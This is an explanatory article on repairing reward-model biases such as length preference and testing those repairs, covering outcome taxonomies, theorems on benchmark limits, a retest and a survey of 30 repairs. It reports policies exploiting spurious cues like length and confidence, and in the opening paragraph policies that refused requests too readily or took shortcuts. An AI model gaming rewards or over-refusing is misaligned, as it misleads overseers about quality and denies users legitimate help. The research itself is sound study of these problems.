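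Other length penalties have had different side effects. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Miao and colleagues in which policies trained with a similar penalty still deteriorated late in training and began refusing requests too readily. The write-up *side effects of length penalty in rl* reports more reassuring results from experiments that penalised long reasoning while training Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on mathematics. The researchers found some laziness and shortcuts but nothing they considered too concerning, and one measure of how faithfully the models reported their reasoning improved. Those experiments penalised the reasoning before an answer, so they are not a direct replication.

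### The possible outcomes of a repair

Lamparth and colleagues classify a repair by comparing a policy optimised on the original reward with one optimised on the repaired reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether the policy's use of any other spurious cue changed.

| True quality | Other spurious cues stay the same | Another spurious cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
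| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They put the length-penalty experiment in the bottom right cell, treating TriviaQA accuracy as true quality and stated confidence as the other spurious cue. If brevity caused the drop in accuracy and the small rise in confidence was incidental, overcorrection would describe the result better.

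Overcorrection can happen because the repair is too strong or because it discards useful information that the cue carried. A developer can distinguish these causes by testing weaker versions of the repair. If one of them produces a better policy than the original reward does, the full repair was too strong. If none does, weakening the repair won't fix the problem.

### Why a fixed test set can't tell them apart

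Benchmarks such as RewardBench score a reward model on questions and answers collected in advance. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score of this kind can reliably distinguish between success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection. Adding questions, measuring more cues or knowing the true quality of every answer in the test set doesn't help.

The proof uses one reward model, one repair, one test set and four starting models. The reward is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and quality, and the repair subtracts length. Every test score is the same in all four cases, because the test never involves the starting model. The starting models differ only in how length is related to confidence and quality in their own answers. As in the earlier example, removing the length bonus changes average confidence by −1/β times the correlation between length and confidence.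 The change in quality follows the same rule. At β = 1, the results are:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

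The published proof has +0.5 instead of −0.5 in the first column, so its policies become less confident in the two middle cases. These cases still count as side effect and substitution because the definition includes any change in another spurious cue, even a reduction. Calling a reduction "substitution" is strange, but reversing the sign gives the worrying case, an increase, and leaves the argument intact.

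The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. It also requires the test answers to be distributed differently from the starting model's answers. If the starting model wrote the test answers and the developer knows β, the developer can estimate what the optimised policy will do by weighting each answer by exp(r/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

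Accuracy scores also don't measure the scale of the rewards. A repair that halves every reward leaves accuracy unchanged but has the same effect as doubling β, the weight on the KL penalty. This can change both the quality of the policy's responses and how much the policy relies on spurious cues.

The second theorem is more encouraging. It shows that a developer can identify the outcome by measuring the average quality and the average level of each spurious cue in both optimised policies. The proof is short because these quantities define the cells of the first table.

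The developer still needs a trustworthy measure of quality and a list of cues to check. A bias toward an unlisted cue can grow unnoticed, so such a test can rule out substitution only among the measured cues. Averages can also hide changes that cancel out, such as more confidence on hard questions and less on easy ones.

### A retest of two length repairs

Lamparth and colleagues also retested the length calibration by Huang and colleagues, which subtracts the average reward at each length, and the method by Fein and colleagues, which removes a direction from the activations. They used a small Llama model to write 64 answers to each prompt, then selected the answers that each of five reward models scored highest before and after each correction.

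The calibration cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled answers to all AlpacaEval prompts, but it rose slightly among answers to the same prompt, from 0.103 to 0.116. Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, so the same-prompt correlation matters more for selection.

A repair can improve one figure and worsen the other. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words that both score 1, and another has answers of 500 and 600 words that both score 3. Length makes no difference within either prompt, but a straight line fitted to all four answers rises by about 0.47 per 100 words. Calibrating the scores by subtracting that line introduces a length penalty within each prompt, where the longer answer now scores about 0.47 less than the shorter one.

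The table shows the selection results. A length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 50% means that the repaired reward model chose answers as good as those the original chose.

| Reward model | Win rate after calibration | Win rate after removing a direction | Mathematics accuracy, original | After calibration | After removing a direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 50.4% | 54.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
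| Allen Institute (Llama, 8B) | 48.7% | 46.2% | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-V2-8B (Llama) | 50.1% | 51.5% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen, 8B) | 48.2% | 51.7% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen, 0.6B) | 51.2% | 51.8% | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

The calibration made two reward models' selections on AlpacaEval significantly worse and two others' significantly better. Most of these effects are small, although the Allen Institute's model also lost 3.6 points on mathematics. The retest did not measure other cues, so it can't show whether the losses came from substitution or overcorrection.

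Removing a direction did better overall, but it also produced the lowest win rate in the table. Its average gain on mathematics, from 62.1% to 62.8%, came almost entirely from the old DeBERTa model.

The comparison was not neutral. Lamparth, Fein and Mykel Kochenderfer co-wrote both the critique and the paper that introduced the better-performing repair. They estimated the direction from long and short answers to the same prompt, which suits a test that compares such answers. They ran the calibration at only one strength, although Huang and colleagues let users adjust it. A weaker calibration might have avoided some of the losses.

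### Thirty repairs, none certified

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough evidence to certify success by their standard.

| Evidence about the optimised policy | Repairs |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but the study did not measure enough other cues | 12 |
| No measurement that isolates the repair's effect on quality | 13 |

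Two of the five with a fall in quality are the repairs from the retest. The original researchers called the fall in a third statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. The twelve in the second row include RRM, Crome and ODIN. Some of these studies tracked length or refusals, but none of the 30 measured the policy's confidence, the cue that rose in the length-penalty experiment.

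A repair may still work without being certified as a clean success, because any change in another spurious cue disqualifies it, even if the answers improve. A developer might reasonably accept slightly more formatting for a large gain in accuracy. The survey is better evidence that researchers have been checking too few cues than that their repairs fail.

### What fixed benchmarks do predict

A benchmark score may help predict how well a reward model works in use, even though it can't determine the outcome. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared scores on their benchmark with results from using the reward models. The scores correlated strongly with best-of-N results and gave a helpful signal for PPO. About 70% of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, which reduces the risk of overlap with the tests that developers use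 for trained policies.

The prediction was weaker when the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages. Training results could then drop significantly, so the reward model with the highest score was not always the best choice. This fits the first theorem, in which changing only the starting model changes the outcome.

RewardBench 2 also includes questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." For these, it goes beyond rankings and checks whether the gap in reward between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. This can reveal arbitrary preferences among correct answers, but doubling or halving every reward would leave the result unchanged.

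Preference Proxy Evaluations tests which benchmark measures match the results of RLHF. Frick, Li and colleagues describe its two datasets in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*. One contains 16,038 pairs of answers with human votes from Chatbot Arena. The other has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, all labelled as correct or incorrect. The researchers computed 12 measures, including how often a reward model picks the answer people preferred or the correct one, and compared them with the performance of language models after RLHF.

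A benchmark can lose its predictive value as reward models improve. The Preference Proxy Evaluations paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), reports that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

Even the original RewardBench is informative when reward models vary widely in quality. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Xueru Wen and colleagues with ten reward models trained on data with different amounts of label noise. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with PPO results. But reward models with similar accuracy could lead to policies of substantially different quality. Accuracy often changes little when developers remove a bias, so a benchmark is of limited use for judging the repair.

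Fixed tests are most useful for catching severe damage. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), weighting bias removal too heavily minimised the measured bias but significantly reduced RewardBench accuracy. A developer who saw that drop would know to lower the weight before training a policy.

A benchmark can also make a useful repair look harmful. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a method that adjusts individual neurons in a reward model. When the method targeted a bias related to paragraphs, accuracy fell on the RewardBench pairs where the better answer had less of that cue, even though the repair should have helped on those pairs. Yet adjusting the same neurons improved results on later alignment benchmarks.

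### What a convincing test would report

A convincing test of a repair would optimise the same starting model on the original and the repaired reward, using several seeds for each. Best-of-N sampling takes less compute, so it is a good first version of the test. If the repair passes, a short reinforcement-learning run can test it under the kind of optimisation developers use. Repeating the test with a starting model from a different family would show whether the result depends on the original starting model.

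The test should measure quality by correct answers or careful human ratings, because an LLM judge may share the reward model's biases. It should report length, sycophancy, formatting and confidence, and show accuracy alongside confidence so that readers can tell a rise in confidence from a rise in errors. It should measure correlations between a cue and the reward among answers to the same prompt.

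Researchers should also report the spread of rewards before and after the repair, and how far each policy moved from the starting model. Without these figures, readers could mistake a change in the strength of optimisation for the effect of removing a bias. Testing the repair at several strengths would show whether a milder version works better. For a length repair, researchers should also ask the starting model the same questions, with an instruction to be equally brief, to measure how much brevity alone reduces accuracy.
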